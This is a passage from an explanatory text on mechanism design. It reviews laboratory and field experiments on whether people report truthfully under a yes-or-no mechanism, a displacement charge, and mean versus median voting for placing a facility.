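The mistakes under the yes-or-no mechanism were often harmless. Of the 90 pairs in which somebody departed from the best strategy, 60 still reached an equilibrium in which the project went ahead. The project failed in 30 of the 180 cases, and only one of those was an equilibrium. So people hardly ever got stuck in a bad equilibrium, which was the danger Saijo and colleagues identified. The results better fit a simpler explanation, that people find the truthful strategy more reliably when every lie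 lowers their payoff.

The charges may also have discouraged honesty. Nobody received the money, so an honest pair earned 420 points in total, while a pair that blocked the project earned 476.

This result gives planners reason to be cautious about the displacement charge, because some lies under it also leave the liar no worse off. People may report about as unreliably under the charge as they did under the yes-or-no mechanism. But the experiment did not test the charge, and the two mechanisms it compared differed in their payoffs as well as in their equilibria.

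Saijo and Yamato say that payoff tables give a mechanism its best chance. If a mechanism fails when people can look up the result of every choice, it will probably fail elsewhere too. Success with the tables is weaker evidence, because residents in a real town don't have them. The experimenters also assigned each person's preferences, so they always knew who had told the truth. The experiments tested how well people find a best strategy when the tables show it, but not whether residents would accept being charged or whether an inspector would catch a false address.

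### The mean and the median with real voters

Theory predicts different behaviour under the mean and the median. Suppose the residents of Street A live at 0, 2 and 10, and can report only places from 0 to 10. Under the mean rule, honest reports put the facility at 4, and the resident at 2 would like to pull it left. In equilibrium she reports 0, while the other two report their true locations. The facility goes to 3.33, which is still to her right, so she would exaggerate further if she could. Under the median rule, she has no reason to exaggerate.

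*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment comparing mean and median voting, in which participants divided a fixed budget among several public projects. Theory predicts extreme proposals under the mean. Participants behaved as predicted when the equilibrium strategy was easy to identify. This supports the theory, but it also suggests that fewer people manipulate a rule when it is harder to see how. An untruthful rule may therefore do better in practice than its worst case suggests, at least until residents learn to exploit it.

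The median results are harder to apply to placing a facility on a street. When a budget has several parts, the medians of the separate parts may not add up to the total, so Puppe and Rollmann used a version of the median rule that adjusts them to match it. Theory predicts only that people will often be sincere under this version, and the results were mixed. With one facility on a street, the median needs no adjustment and honesty is always a best strategy, so the mixed results are weak evidence against the plain median.

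In real votes, people can also choose not to take part. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, ran a field experiment on how using the mean or the median affects turnout when people divide a budget between two public projects. Turnout matters because a truthful rule can use only the reports it receives. On Street A, if the resident at 0 stays home and the planner breaks ties to the right, the median moves from 2 to 10 even though nobody has lied. The social cost for all three residents rises from 10 to 18.
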